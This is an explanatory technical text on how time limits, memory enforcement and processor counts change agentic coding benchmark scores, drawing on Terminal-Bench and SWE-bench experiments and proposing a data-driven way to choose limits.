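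### Commands that do not return

The programs in these experiments read some input, print an answer and stop. An agent that works in a terminal issues one command after another, and many useful commands behave differently:

```
git commit
python3 -m http.server 8000
make -j$(nproc)
```

The first command normally opens a text editor and waits for the user to describe a change. If the agent does not recognise this, the command never finishes. The second starts a web server, which is supposed to keep running, so the agent should have started it in the background. A runner that only waits for the command to end will wait until the timeout with both commands.

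A terminal therefore needs a short time limit for each command and a much longer one for the whole task. When a command reaches the short limit, say a minute, the runner can show the agent the output so far and let it decide whether to wait, type an answer or interrupt the command. The runner also has to clean up later than it would for a single program. Killing the process tree after every command would stop a server that the agent's next command or the final tests need, so the runner should kill everything only after those tests.

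The third command starts one compiler process per processor core. Like the numerical libraries that start one thread per core, it may count every core of the host. If each compiler process needs 300 megabytes, the command needs 2.4 gigabytes on a machine with eight cores and 28.8 gigabytes on one with 96. In a four-gigabyte container, the same agent would succeed on the small machine and fail on the large one.

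### Six memory and processor settings

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a collection of tasks for coding agents that specifies how much memory and processor capacity each task should have. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran these tasks on its own machines, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

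The cause was how the system enforced the specifications. Container-management software uses two memory values, an amount that it guarantees and a limit at which the kernel kills the container, as with control-group limits on a single machine. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount. This left no *headroom*, the gap between the resources a task is specified to need and the limit at which it is killed, so a momentary peak could end a run. The service behind the public leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed the specification.

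Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks with six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | – |
| Limit at three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The middle figure in the last column follows from the published ones, because success rose by almost 4 points between three times the specification and no limit. The fall in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The accompanying change in success could easily be due to chance, which alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 40% of such comparisons (p = 0.40).

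Anthropic's explanation is that most runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. An agent without a workable plan may try one heavy tool after another until it reaches the limit, and more memory only lets it continue. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, so an increase of about 2 points would also be expected if roughly half the rescued runs had succeeded. The experiment could not distinguish an increase of that size from no improvement.

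Above three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every rescued run had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the increase. The rest must have come from runs that would not have crashed at the lower limit but went better with more resources. Anthropic found that agents could now install large packages, start resource-intensive subprocesses and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

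### The bn-fit-modify task

In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, which describes how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. Some language models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other language models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and they succeed under either limit.

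Under the tight limit, the task therefore tests both whether a model can fit the network and whether it chooses a method that uses little memory. That could be reasonable to test, since real machines have limits too. But two models that are equally good at the mathematics may score differently because of the methods they usually choose. Whether that choice affects the score depends on the memory limit, which readers of the leaderboard may never see. It would be fairer to state the limit in the task, since a model might choose differently if it were told.

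Anthropic found a change in the same direction, but of a different size, with several of its own models. It also varied the memory available for 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in software projects, with ten attempts at each problem. The success rate was only 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the usual memory. These tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect is plausible.

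### Small differences and repeated runs

Running the benchmark once with each setting could not detect an effect of 1.54 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. The same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed between runs. Setting the models to always choose their most likely output did not remove the variation.

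Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise, but slowly. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of their results, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.7. Anthropic's 1.54-point difference would be about twice that standard error on 500 problems, but it is less clear on the smaller set of 227 that Anthropic used. Scores rose at every step as memory increased, which makes a real effect more likely, but Anthropic gives no significance level for this experiment.

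Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the settings are known and equal. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy, but it did not measure this effect. An agent's time limit usually includes time spent waiting for the model, so slow responses could cause a timeout even if every command in the terminal ran at full speed.

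Time limits can have a much larger effect than memory. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same tasks. They kept the same OpenAI model but replaced the software that passes its commands to the terminal, and success fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the agent was no less capable with the replacement software but ran out of time, though the two scores alone would probably suggest that it was less capable.

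### Eight hours for every task

Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom, then chose time, processor and memory settings that did not affect the final scores. The agent now has eight hours for each task. The most capable models rarely or never reach that limit, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the maximum length.

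Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and still timed out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, and its running times varied widely. A setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the maintainers had not enabled it. So even a very generous limit can affect some models more than others.

The main drawback of the long limit is the machine time it uses. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's 500 runs get stuck. The five stuck runs occupy their containers for a total of 2.5 hours with a 30-minute limit, and 40 hours with an eight-hour limit. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but in synchronous training a single stuck agent could delay the update by eight hours. A separate limit on each command would prevent many of these cases, including the one where a text editor waits for a message.

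A long time limit also makes the score a weaker measure of speed. An agent that solves a task in seven minutes gets the same credit as one that needs seven hours, and an agent that tries every possibility has time to finish. Under a 30-minute limit, only the seven-minute agent would have passed. A benchmark with a long limit should therefore publish the time and cost of each run next to the score, so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

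### Choosing a limit from data

The same method works for other benchmarks and for training. The first step is to run the tasks with far more time and memory than they should need, and to record when each run ended, whether it succeeded and how much memory it used at its peak. For time, one such experiment is enough to estimate the effect of every shorter limit, because a run that succeeded after 40 minutes would have failed with a limit of 30. Here is an invented example with 1,000 runs and an initial limit of eight hours:

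| Time limit | Successful runs | Score | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 410 | 41.0% | 480 |
| 30 minutes | 520 | 52.0% | 290 |
| 1 hour | 575 | 57.5% | 150 |
| 2 hours | 594 | 59.4% | 70 |
| 4 hours | 599 | 59.9% | 35 |
| 8 hours | 600 | 60.0% | 20 |

The score rises steeply at first and barely rises after two hours. A two-hour limit loses six successful runs, or 0.6 points, which is less than the usual difference between two repetitions of a benchmark. It also saves at least 120 hours of machine time, because the 20 runs that never finished would each stop six hours earlier.

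The limit then needs an allowance for slower machines. If another laboratory's machines take 50% longer, two hours there correspond to only 80 minutes here, where the curve is still rising. A limit of three hours would give those machines the equivalent of two hours here. Plotting each task and each model separately would also help, because the overall curve would not show whether the six lost runs all came from one naturally long task or one slow model.

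Memory needs more care because an agent may react to a limit. If an installation fails, some agents will try a method that uses less memory and succeed, so recorded peaks can't show exactly what would happen with less memory. The designer has to repeat the runs at several limits, as Anthropic did, and can use the recorded peaks to choose which limits to try.

The curve for memory may also have more than one flat part. In Anthropic's experiment, scores were level within noise up to three times the specification and then rose. Anthropic considers three times a reasonable limit for Terminal-Bench 2.0 because it removes about two thirds of the infrastructure errors and still pushes agents to use resources sparingly. For the limit to have no influence on the score, it would have to be high enough for even heavy methods to fit, which is closer to what Terminal-Bench 4.0 did. The choice depends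 on whether the benchmark is meant to reward sparing use of resources.

Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed amount and the kill limit for every task. A task specified at 2 gigabytes could have a guarantee of 2 and a limit of 6. A machine with 64 gigabytes can meet the guarantees of 32 such containers, but they would need 192 gigabytes if they all reached their limits at once. The number of containers per machine is therefore a test condition, and a published result should state it along with the limits, how the system enforces them and how many runs ended at each one.

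A limit chosen in this way can become outdated when new models work longer or use heavier tools. Changing it also affects old results. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering scheme, a correction to the final tests only requires regrading existing runs, but a change to the agent's resources requires running every agent again.
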